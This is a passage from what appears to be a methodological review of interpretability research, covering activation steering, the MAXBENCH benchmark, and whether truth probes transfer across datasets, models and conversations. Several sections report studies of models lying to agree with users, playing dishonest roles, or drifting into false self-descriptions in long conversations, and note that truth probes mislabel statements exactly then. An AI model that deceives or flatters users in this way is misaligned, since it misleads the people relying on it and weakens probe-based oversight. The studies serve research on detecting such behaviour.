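A shape can pass every control in the previous section and still play no part in the computation a researcher wants to explain. As described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8. Feucht and colleagues learned this by changing activations, and a plot of the circle could not have shown it. They located the addition at the final token in layer 18, but probes found no reliable circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25. When they copied part of the activation for "6+8=" into a months question at layer 18, the model named the month that matched the sum about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they copied from months questions into addition prompts, the model gave the sum (or the sum plus 100) in over 60% of cases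 and never a month.

### How steering tests a geometry

Steering changes an activation while the model runs and lets the later layers finish the computation. To test a geometry, a researcher takes a point s from the fitted line, plane or curve and mixes it into the current activation h:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

With α = 1, the point replaces the activation completely. The researcher then checks whether the output matches the concept value for s. A common alternative is to add a multiple of a concept direction d to the activation, so that h′ = h + αd.

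The two operations have different side effects. In the four-point example, adding the day direction to "On Monday" gives exactly "On Tuesday", at (0, 2). Replacing the activation with the Tuesday centroid gives (2, 3), halfway between "On Tuesday" and "Last Tuesday", which changes the day correctly but loses the information about the template.

A good probe can't substitute for this test, because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

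w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ d,

where d is the difference in means between two groups and Σ_W is the covariance within the groups. With a small λ, w avoids coordinates that vary a lot within the groups, which helps detection. With a very large λ, w points along d. For example, if d = (1, 1) and the variances are 4 and 1, setting λ to zero gives a direction along (1, 4), 31 degrees away from d.

One experiment compared steering and probing for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, adjusting the steering strength so that every direction changed the predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means than those that worked best for probing. A probe direction's failure to steer the model is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

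### The MAXBENCH comparison

Appapogu and colleagues built MAXBENCH to compare geometries for concepts with many values. Four of its six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles and plants) divide into categories, such as mammals and birds. The other two are days of the week and years. For each entity, such as "lion" or "Egypt", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end in its name. The researchers removed the name and recorded the activation at the end of the remaining text, where the model is about to produce the name.

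The researchers then used ten methods to locate each concept. Two find a single direction through the origin. Five find an affine subspace of up to 16 dimensions, centred on the average of the concept's activations. The others are a sparse autoencoder, a mixture of factor analysers and a spline through the centroids. The researchers used the spline mainly for the day concepts.

The experiments used ten data splits for each concept with categories, to check that the results did not depend on particular examples. Five splits each left out a whole category, such as all birds, and five left out individual entities. For days and years, the splits left out some of the values.

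The test uses five ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the concepts. For each one, the researchers drew 30 random points from the fitted geometry and mixed each into the model's activation, most strongly at the start of the reply. Another language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, graded the resulting 150 replies on four scales from 0 to 2:

- **Concept:** whether the reply mentions the concept in its normal sense. "The eagle circled" scores 2 for animals, and a Jaguar car scores 1.
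- **Diversity:** how evenly the replies cover the concept.
- **Fluency:** whether the text is readable.
- **Instruction:** whether the reply still attempts the task.

The diversity score uses entropy. If a share p_i of all mentions goes to entity i, the score for entities is

D = −Σ p_i log p_i / log Z,

where Z is the number of possible entities or, if nobody knows that number, the number of replies. A similar score for categories is added to it. Days have no categories, so their score is 2D. Naming all seven days equally often gives 2, while naming only Monday and Tuesday gives 0.71.

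The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the four scales, so one low score makes the overall score low. For example, scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.2 give about 0.6. The table shows averages over all concepts and splits, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B shortened to Llama and Qwen.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best affine method | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
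| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Single direction (difference in means) | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Random points around the centroid | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

On the three larger models, prompting (telling the model to talk about the concept, with three worked examples) beat every method that changes activations. Prompting is better for someone who only wants text about animals, but it doesn't show how the model represents animals.

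The affine methods also led models to name entities absent from the fitting data. On Gemma-3-1B, factor analysis produced about 72 mentions of new animals. The fitted geometry is therefore not limited to its examples, although pushing a model towards animals in general could also make it name others it knows.

### Position and shape

The random points scatter in every direction around the centroid and ignore the fitted shape, so they show how much of a score comes from the concept's position alone. On Gemma-3-1B, they matched the best affine method on diversity (1.53 each) but had a lower concept score (1.12 against 1.64). In this model, being near the centroid was enough to produce varied entities, and the fitted directions mainly helped keep the replies on the subject.

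The subspaces and single directions differ in position as well as dimension, which also complicates the comparison between them. The affine methods scored about the same with one dimension as with 16, and they did worse in all four models when the researchers moved the subspaces' centre to the origin. The single directions pass through the origin, so their low scores are probably due more to the missing offset than to having only one dimension.

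Activations share a large common mean, so the offset includes more than the concept's position. A point near the origin is unlike any natural activation, and mixing it in could damage the reply regardless of the concept. Centring the same subspaces on the mean of ordinary text would show how much of the benefit is specific to the concept.

The random points did much worse on the other three models, and Appapogu and colleagues suggest that the centroid alone may not be enough for these models. Gemma-3-27B still wrote fairly fluent text (1.62) but rarely mentioned the concept (0.36), while fluency fell to 0.64 in Llama and 0.27 in Qwen.

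Garbled text is weak evidence about a concept's shape, since the noise may have been too strong. The benchmark sets the spread of its samples so that their lengths match those of natural activations, but this does not keep their directions natural. In thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the centroid. Adding noise as long as the centroid therefore makes the centroid only 41% longer but turns it by 45 degrees. Repeating the test with weaker noise would help to show whether the garbling comes from the concept's shape or from the strength of the noise.

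Unrelated nouns, such as "king", "door" and "bread", serve as a control. They should not share a simple geometry, so they should score poorly in a subspace of few dimensions. They did score poorly on Gemma-3-1B and Llama, but on Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods on Qwen, some real concepts scored even lower. A high score in those cases is therefore weak evidence of structure specific to a concept.

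The days of the week allow a comparison between a curve and a flat subspace.

| Method, days only | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Best affine method | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The affine methods also worked with some days missing, so the second row is the fairer comparison. On equal data, the curve tied with the best affine method on one model and did worse on the other two. On Gemma-3-1B, the best affine method scored 1.81, while prompting scored only 0.86.

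These scores can't show whether the days form a ring. The benchmark measures whether a region produces the right words, and a filled disc may do that just as well as a ring. Random points in a plane fall in every direction from the centre, so they can produce all seven days, as points on a circle can.

MAXBENCH also tests only five instructions and one layer per model, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge does not always agree with people. The grading is also lenient enough that "traffic" and "road" get full marks for vehicles, so a high concept score does not show that the geometry excludes related subjects.

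### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested shape more directly. They compared the curve through a concept's activations with the curve through the model's outputs, then steered between concept values to see whether the outputs stayed on the output curve.

To fit the output curve for weekdays, they recorded the probability of each day name and put all remaining probability into an eighth class, "other". They averaged these distributions over the questions with the same answer and took the square root of each probability. The squares of the new coordinates sum to 1, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. They then fitted a spline on the sphere through the seven points. The distance between two distributions p and q is

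|√p − √q| / √2,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The distance along the curve is the sum of many short steps of this kind.

The steering experiment moved the final token's activation in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B from one centroid to another, such as Tuesday to Friday, in 50 steps. It compared a path along the activation curve with a straight line. At each step, it averaged the outputs over 16 prompts and measured the distance from this average to the nearest point on the output curve.

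The table gives the result for the curved path first and the straight path second.

| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the output curve | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.999 / 0.71 | 0.999 / 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs during steering | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

Probability moved in order from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday along the activation curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words together received more probability than any single concept value.

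Sarfati and colleagues saw a similar effect when they steered a model's predictions from a normal distribution with mean 300 towards one with mean 500. By the time straight-line steering had brought the mean to 500, the predictions were much too spread out. Steering along the curve kept them close to the intended distribution.

In the experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, the two paths also differed in how much of the activation they changed. Curved steering changed only the 64 leading principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the whole activation. In the weekday and letter results, straight paths strayed nearly three times as far from natural outputs as curved paths did. Replacing the whole activation cannot explain this gap, because with only 49 and 48 prompts, the 64 components cover all the variation between prompts.

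A harder problem is that the curve passes through every centroid. A path along it from Tuesday to Friday visits the Wednesday and Thursday centroids, so it will produce those days in order if each centroid produces its own day. Straight segments joining neighbouring centroids would do the same. The results show that a direct line across the ring is a poor route, but testing the curve between neighbouring days would require comparing it with those segments. The comparison matters because Gupta and colleagues found that the days look more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

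Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting the search from a straight line. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 with the curved path and 0.42 with a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 and 0.24.

In another experiment, the researchers assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid, so Llama could not have learned the shape from ordinary word associations. They gave Llama a long random walk across the grid, fitted a surface to its activations, and steered along one axis at a time. The predicted position moved along that axis and changed little along the other.

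All these tests use concepts with a known order or layout, which the fitting method needs. In the weekday, month, letter and age questions, the answer is also itself a weekday, month, letter or age, and layer 28 is close to the output. This may partly explain why the activations there resemble the output distributions. Feucht and colleagues found that the circle of answers appears after the model has done the addition, so steering at layer 28 can't show that the model used the circle to calculate, though it can show that later layers read the answer from that region.

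### Other geometries that would also work

A successful intervention shows that a geometry is sufficient to produce an effect in the model, layer and prompts tested. Other geometries may produce the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why with a linear approximation. For a small steering vector v, the change in the output scores is about Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of the activation. If another vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then

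J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.

The vectors v and v + u therefore steer the model equally well, although they point in different directions. Even if no direction in a large model has exactly zero effect, directions with very small effects cause nearly the same problem.

The experiments covered five traits, including politeness and sentiment, in one middle layer of two models. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Steering vectors from two different methods also produced similar scores, even when their cosine similarity was as low as −0.54. But similar scores are informative only if both vectors changed the output substantially, since two vectors with almost no effect would also produce similar scores.

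An intervention can also produce the right answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. This shift is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate parts of the network that would otherwise stay inactive.

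Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such hidden routes into four language models. The added units stayed inactive on all the normal test prompts, so they knew exactly which interventions depended on those units. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successful interventions that used a hidden route tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful ones. Keeping an intervention near natural activations, as a path along a fitted curve is meant to do, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is using its normal computation.

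A better check was to restrict later neurons to the range they show in natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

Hidden routes seem rare in some unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task for one method, which searched for an effective subspace after the researchers had excluded the main directions of variation. Such searches are especially prone to finding hidden routes because they keep whatever produces the desired output. The reverse test by Wurgaft and colleagues also optimises activations to produce chosen outputs, so the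 same check would be useful there.

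## Testing whether a result holds on other prompts, datasets and contexts

An intervention shows what a geometry does on the prompts tested, but it may do something different on others. To find out where a result holds, researchers fit a direction or shape on one set of inputs and apply it unchanged to inputs that differ in a known way. The held-out categories in MAXBENCH were such a test, but only the entities were new. Other studies also change the type of text, the task or the preceding conversation.

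### One neuron in four corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) warned early on, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, that a result found on one dataset may not hold on others. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, passages from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final layer's activation at a special token that represents the whole sentence. They then chose a neuron, meaning one of the activation's 768 coordinates, and read the ten sentences with the highest values in each corpus.

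The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top question-answering passages began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a label that would not fit the others.

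Annotators looked for patterns in such sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets contained randomly chosen sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern among a direction's top sentences is therefore not evidence that the model uses that direction.

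Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how the corpora are arranged in activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and sentences that are close together tend to be alike. The sentences farthest along any direction often come from one small part of the region, so they resemble each other. In another corpus, a different group of similar sentences lies farthest along the same direction.

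They distinguish three kinds of concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction along which it becomes more common, whatever the starting point.
- A **dataset-level concept** has such a direction only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A **local concept** forms clusters but has no direction.

To look for global and dataset-level concepts, they used word counts as a stand-in. For each neuron and each of 915 tokens, they sorted the sentences into five groups by the neuron's value and checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs within a single corpus, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora. About one in 14 of the relationships found in one corpus therefore held in all four. Chance would produce almost none, so some global directions do seem to exist. The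 tokens involved most often were quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is".

The study covers one small model, mostly at one layer and one token, so it can't establish how common the problem is in later models. It also examines neurons and random directions through their most extreme examples. Most later studies instead fit a direction to labelled examples of a chosen concept, which makes the direction more likely to be related to that concept. Following one concept through wider and wider samples helps show how well such directions transfer.

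### Truth, from single templates to 41 datasets

Researchers have tested truth more widely in this way than any other concept. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) began with curated sets of simple statements, with a different template for each set, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." They read the activation at the full stop ending each statement. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the first two principal components of each set's activations separated true statements from false ones.

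The directions from different sets did not always match. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain a second feature, such as how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so truth and association are positively correlated in plain statements about cities and negatively correlated in statements with "not".

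A small calculation shows what this would do. Let t be the truth direction and a the association direction, and assume that they are perpendicular. The difference between the true and false centroids is then t + a for plain statements and t − a for negated ones. The dot product of these two differences is

(t + a)·(t − a) = |t|² − |a|².

The two measured directions therefore point roughly the same way if truth is the stronger feature, are perpendicular if the features are equally strong, and point roughly opposite ways if association is stronger. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned in later layers. The average of t + a and t − a is t, so fitting a probe to both sets should remove the effect of association.

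Adding the opposite statements to the training data raised average accuracy on other datasets. For the city statements, most of the gain came from a single test set, negated statements about Spanish words, so the probe may mainly have become better at handling "not". The number comparisons are stronger evidence, because adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped on test sets that look nothing like them.

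A wider training set can improve a direction for classification but make it worse for steering. To test steering, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured the effect on a scale where 1 means that the model accepts them as confidently as true ones. For difference-in-means directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated city statements to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26.

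In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored 82% on new questions from that set. On the eight test datasets, it scored 54%, where guessing would give 50%, while probes trained on the 41 datasets scored about 70%.

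The number of examples mattered much less than the number of datasets. Using 10 examples per dataset (about 410 in total) worked about as well as using 800 (about 32,800 in total). More examples from the same dataset reduce the random error in a direction, but they share that dataset's peculiarities.

Using varied datasets also can't remove a confound that many of them share. When a dataset had only correct answers, Liu and colleagues usually had GPT models write convincing false ones, so a probe could partly learn to recognise GPT-written text. This can't fully explain the probes' accuracy, because a difference-in-means probe scored 73% on Story Cloze and 71% on CoPA, two test sets that come with their own wrong answers.

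Their probe also combines the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. These heads can come from different layers, so the probe doesn't correspond to a single direction in one layer. Probes on ordinary layer activations were at least three percentage points less accurate.

### Whether truth directions agree across tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to detect whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar sets of factual questions but often failed on other tasks. Training on the other six datasets did not eliminate the problem, nor did using a more flexible classifier that chose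 among 16 small networks.

The paper counts any cosine below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, so "orthogonal" is too strong a word for its results. In the 3,584 dimensions of its main model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so probes with a cosine of 0.4 would have a good deal in common. The cosines also accounted for only 35% of the variation in how well the probes transferred.

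One reason may be that the ordinary cosine is a poor way to compare probes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight it by the covariance Σ of the test activations. For probes w_A and w_B,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B).

The weighted cosine of two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their weighted cosine is 0.96, because the activations hardly vary along the second coordinate, where the probes differ. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which wrongly suggests that their scores conflict.

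Over many pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Part of this close fit follows from the measure itself, because the probe trained on the test dataset classifies it almost perfectly, so a high correlation with that probe's scores nearly guarantees good performance. The measure also requires labelled data from the new domain, which a researcher could use to test transfer directly.

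Ying and colleagues tested probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They measured the probes' performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying (chance is 0.5). In one, the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie.

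A probe trained on that second kind of lying scored 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, far below chance, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. This makes sense if the probe partly reflected literal truth, since its training labels were reversed. Some probes therefore fail to transfer because truth and honesty are different concepts that coincide in ordinary statements.

A probe trained on all the domains together worked well on each of them. To find out what it shared with the narrower probes, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then did the same for each domain separately. The directions from the joint training classified every domain well, while those found afterwards worked on their own domain but were close to chance on the others. Ying and colleagues conclude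 that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed.

A probe can succeed on all its training domains even if they share no feature. If each domain's activations vary along that domain's own direction and hardly at all along the others, the sum of those directions will classify every domain. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their steering results in Llama-3.1-8B, where specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers on average and the general direction slightly reduced it.

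The stronger test is to leave a whole task out of the training data and then try the probe on it. The probes of Liu and colleagues were about 70% accurate on such tasks, while those of Azizian and colleagues lost much of their performance. The two studies also define the concept differently. One mostly uses labels for answers supplied by the researchers, and the other uses labels for the model's own answers, where a probe can also use signs that a question was difficult. The results suggest that tasks share some information about truth, but too little for a probe to be reliable on a new task.

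Small samples can make directions look less similar than they are. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed the difference in means between right and wrong answers for three tasks in five models, using at most about 50 questions per task. No two tasks had directions with a cosine above 0.31.

Their signal-to-noise ratio, S, can be used to estimate the expected cosine even between two samples of the same task. S is the length of the average difference divided by the average standard deviation per coordinate. With D coordinates and n questions, sampling error accounts for about D/(nS²) of the squared length of the average difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, D is 4,096, n is 50 and S is 11.2, so sampling error accounts for about 65% and the expected cosine is only about 0.35. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where S is 14.9, the expected cosine would be about 0.68.

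The largest cosines between directions from different tasks were 0.10 in Llama and 0.31 in Qwen. If the other tasks were equally noisy, correcting for sampling error would raise these to about 0.3 and 0.5. The directions still differ, but they are not nearly perpendicular.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested transfer by choosing the answer that scored highest along each direction. They compared this with choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability per token. In three small models, a direction from science questions raised accuracy on biology questions by 5 to 20 percentage points, but lowered it by 11 to 27 points on a sentence-completion task. When the model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3% with the direction and 36.0% without it. They attribute the poor transfer to the change in answer format, but the questions had changed too.

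Further training of a model can also limit where a direction is valid. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitions, facts, logic and fiction and tested them on lies told to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 for both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively for the chat versions. Each version had its own separately trained probes, so the arrangement of the concepts differed between versions, and a measurement from a base model may not describe the chat model built from it.

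### How context moves concepts

The truth studies mostly compare whole datasets, which differ in many ways at once. Hu and colleagues instead compared the same words in different contexts, combining ordinary text with curated prompts. They used 23 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Sample | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 40 concepts, 100 passages each | How the uses of one word are arranged |
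| Controlled templates | About 300 words, six templates | How different words are arranged in the same context |
| Templates with a larger vocabulary | About 1,000 words, six templates | How a change of context moves each word |

The study compared words using six templates, because the ordinary passages in which words appear differ from one word to the next. The neutral template was "Thinking of the following concept", followed by the word. The other five were about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations and general knowledge.

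As described earlier, a word's shift from the neutral template to another template typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction. The share of the shift's squared length that lies along the average direction is the squared cosine of that angle, or about 40% to 60%. Adding the same vector to every word would therefore miss about half of a typical word's shift, measured by squared length.

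The differences between words were partly predictable. Concrete words shifted in directions closer to the average than abstract words did, with rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and the angle from the average direction. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. Both patterns appeared in all four models that Hu and colleagues analysed in detail, but the correlations leave most of the variation unexplained.

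Hu and colleagues found that different models arranged their representations in similar ways, both for one word across its uses and for different words in the same template. For most pairs of models, unbiased CKA scores at matching depths were above 0.7 in both cases.

They also used one model to predict shifts in another. Suppose we want to know how "hammer" shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. We first measure the cosine s_j between the shift of "hammer" and that of each training word j in Qwen2.5-7B. We then combine the training words' shifts in Llama, φ_j, using those cosines as weights:

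predicted shift = Σ s_j φ_j / Σ |s_j|.

For held-out words, the predictions matched the size and direction of the real shifts better than predictions with shuffled weights did. The direction comparison excluded the average shift, so the predictions captured something specific to each word.

This supports generalizing a result from one model to another when the prompts stay the same, but not from one prompt to another. Two models could agree perfectly on how 300 words are arranged in one template and also agree on a quite different arrangement in the next. The six templates are also similar, all English phrases that begin with "Thinking of", so we don't know whether the shifts would look the same between, say, a news report and a novel.

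### When a direction reverses during a conversation

Context can also change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, supplied both answers to each one, and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". They fitted a probe on basic questions with no earlier conversation, so that factual answers scored higher than non-factual ones. They summarised later results by a margin, which is the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's score, summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers scored higher overall.

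In their first test, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the margin on new factual questions became negative. The probe may therefore have tracked the answer expected of the model, which is normally the factual one.

To remove this confound, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data and looked for a direction that identified factual answers in both settings. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious, and another about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general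 questions.

Scripts from other sources had effects similar to those of conversations the model wrote itself. When a script had the model alternate between arguing for and against its own consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the side it was taking. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, even one about a conscious language model. The model's role therefore seems to matter more than the subject of the text, and Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role play rather than a change in what the model believes.

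The reversals may still come from a confound. Opposite-day examples separate the factual answer from the expected one only under a single instruction, so the refitted direction could still depend on what a role calls for in a longer conversation. The model's answers changed along with the margin, which is consistent with either a real reversal or the confound. The conversation about chakras is the clearer case, because the correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and small in the 4-billion-parameter one, and the researchers tested only a few conversations.

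Under either explanation, a probe used to detect falsehoods would mislabel statements in exactly the conversations where the model has started to make false claims. Steering has a similar weakness, because in some conversations adding the same vector had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points.

### Why a result may fail to transfer

A result may fail to hold on new data only because the baseline has moved, which is worth checking before looking for a deeper explanation. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found individual units inside a model's layers whose values were reliably higher, or reliably lower, for the correct answer than for a wrong answer to the same question. But each question had its own typical range, so the values for correct and wrong answers overlapped heavily when pooled across questions.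 A probe with a fixed threshold would do poorly on such data, although comparing two answers to the same question would still reveal the signal.

If the direction itself fails, there are three main explanations, and each calls for a different test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt set was confounded | Add training examples in which the concept and the suspected confound are opposed | One direction now works on the old inputs, the new ones and inputs left out of training |
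| The direction has a narrow range of validity | Fit a separate direction to the new inputs | It works there, but differs from the old one by more than sampling error |
| The representation changes with context | Keep the question and answer fixed and change only the text before them | The answer moves along a direction that has worked in many other contexts |

Each explanation affects the original claim differently. If the set is confounded, the researcher has measured the wrong thing or a mixture of things, as with truth and association in the city statements. If the range is narrow, the measurement is correct but applies only to some inputs, like the dataset-level concepts of Bolukbasi and colleagues. A curved representation can cause this, as in the study by Sarfati and colleagues. If the representation changes between contexts, the measurement may be correct in both, even though the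 same activation direction can indicate a factual answer in one and a non-factual answer in the other.

Any one of these tests can mislead if run alone. A joint probe may work because it adds up separate directions, so the first test needs inputs left out of training. A confound can also look like a changed representation. On opposite day, the activations moved while the questions and answers stayed the same, but the original direction may have tracked the expected answer.

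To decide between these two explanations, researchers could extend the conversation experiments by training a probe on many role-play conversations, with factual and non-factual answers labelled in each, and testing it on conversations about new topics. If one direction worked across all the conversations, the earlier direction was probably confounded. If no single direction worked, but a separate one could be fitted within each conversation, that would be better evidence that the representation itself changes.

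## Choosing a sample that supports a general claim

The transfer tests in the previous section show where a measured result fails. Researchers can also plan for generality before they collect activations by stating the population the claim covers, working out which units they must sample from it, and calculating how many they need.

### Writing the population into the claim

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, compare two possible titles for one brain-imaging study. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Both titles could be based on the same data, but the second also covers thousands of words that no participant saw. In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Yarkoni argues that a verbal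 claim and the statistical test behind it must refer to roughly the same set of observations.

The claim "Language models represent cyclic concepts as circles" is too general if the evidence is 49 weekday questions in two models. A claim with an explicit population might read: "In the six base models tested, activations at the concept word a quarter of the way through the layers form a ring for at least 90% of the English cyclic concepts on a published list, in news, fiction, reference works and forum posts." This version specifies the concepts, text types, token position, layers and models, so a reader can check whether the sample covers each of them.

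Lakens, Tunç and Tunç object in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept. The objection is fair for a claim about every context in which a model could represent truth. But researchers can define smaller populations, such as all the excerpts in one web corpus that end in a day name. A random sample of those excerpts supports a claim about all of them, but extending the claim to conversations or novels requires a separate argument. A researcher who reports a p-value has already assumed some population, a point Yarkoni made in the title of an earlier reply to Lakens, *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* (2020).

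Models are harder to sample than text. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that a trained model depends on its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and that nobody has established what a representative sample of models would be. For each of four small Pythia models, Trott compared nine training runs that differed only in random seed. Attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at almost the same stage of training in every run, but their positions in the network varied considerably more. A claim about "layer 8" may therefore not hold even for a retrained copy of the same model, so it is safer to state the rule for choosing the layer. It is also safer to name the models than to write "language models".

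### Finding the unit to sample

Prompts are nested within templates, templates within concepts, and concepts within domains such as calendars or music. A study needs to sample multiple templates to support a claim about new wordings, and multiple concepts to support a claim about new concepts, however many prompts it uses for each concept.

Psychologists call it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark, when a researcher generalizes beyond the words tested without accounting for variation among words. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with an older thought experiment. Suppose that people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter happens to draw easy nouns and hard verbs, tests many people, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another draws different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both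 results would replicate with new participants tested on the same words, but neither would be true of nouns and verbs in general.

Ball and colleagues showed that the wording of a prompt can cause the same error. They gave GPT-4 500 random lists of 20 words and asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in each. It was right 48.2% of the time, with a conventional margin of error of about 4 percentage points. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76.2%. The margin of error accounted only for the choice of lists, because all 500 prompts had the same wording.

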